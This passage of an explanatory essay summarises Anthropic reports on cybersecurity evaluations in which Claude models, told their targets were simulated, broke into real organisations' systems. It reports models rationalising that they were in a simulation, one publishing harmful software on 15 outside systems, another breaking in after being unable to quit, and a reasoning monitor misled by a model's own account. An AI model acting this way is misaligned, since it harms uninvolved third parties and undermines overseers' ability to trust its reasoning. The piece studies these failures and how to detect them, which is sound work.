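Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes incidents in which both the people and the agents misjudged the stakes. In the tests, a model had to break into a fictional computer system and find a hidden piece of information. The Claude models were told that everything was simulated and that they had no internet access. But the test machines were connected to the internet, and the models entered the systems of three real organisations. After OpenAI disclosed a similar incident, Anthropic searched 141,006 past runs and found six in which a model had done this.

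Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, which built the tests, knew about the connection. They ran the models without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released products, because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do. That is acceptable in a closed environment, and Anthropic admits that a test with only fictional targets can seem low-risk. In effect, people had assigned these runs to a low risk class in advance, and their instructions led the models to make the same mistake.

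The three models read the situation differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, and continued. Claude Mythos 5 noted early that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet. It then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems showed a date in 2026, and published harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems. An unreleased research model eventually concluded that its target was real and stopped.

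In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, because the models had believed what they were told. It revised this view in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), saying it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It now attributes their behaviour to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which they interpreted evidence in ways that let them carry on.

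Anthropic reached this conclusion partly by restarting the models at various points in the runs and changing the evidence they saw. When the signs that the system was real were clearer, Mythos 5 more often acknowledged that it might do real harm, but it continued about as often as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 was much less likely to continue when there were clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model, which had stopped in the original run, continued in most of the repeats, so it may have stopped the first time by chance.

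Anthropic also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the tool outputs from the run, one at a time and without the earlier context. These copies were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system than the model had been during the task. This resembles the gap that Tang and colleagues found between judging a run and acting in one. The errors were also convenient, as with the German banks' risk estimates, because believing it was in a simulation allowed Mythos 5 to finish its task.

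A model could be right that it is probably in a simulation and still be wrong to continue. Suppose it starts with a 1 in 10,000 chance that its targets are real, then finds evidence that is 100 times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. The chance rises to about 1 in 100. If breaking into a real system would do 1,000 times as much harm as finishing the exercise does good, the expected harm is still about ten times the expected benefit. A model that followed this reasoning strictly would abandon many genuine exercises, because their designers deliberately make them realistic. If someone is available to answer, it would do better to ask whether the targets are real.

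An agent also has to be able to stop. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. According to CBS News' *Another Anthropic model gained access to the open internet, company says*, the model accidentally made its target unreachable and tried eight times to quit, but a configuration error prevented it. It then looked for another way to complete the task and broke into an outside system. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that when Anthropic later questioned the model, it called the system a target built for the exercise in 79 per cent of its answers and a real machine that was part of the exercise in 21 per cent. It never said that the system probably belonged to an unrelated third party.

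Newer models seem to do better, though still not well. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. This time they were right, so Anthropic is unsure how they would behave on real systems.

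Anthropic then tested whether its monitoring programs would have caught the original incidents. The programs that block dangerous actions as they happen caught them reliably. But a new monitor that reviews a model's written reasoning after the run missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. A check on an agent's judgement of the stakes therefore needs evidence independent of the agent's reasoning, such as a record of the network connections the agent has made.
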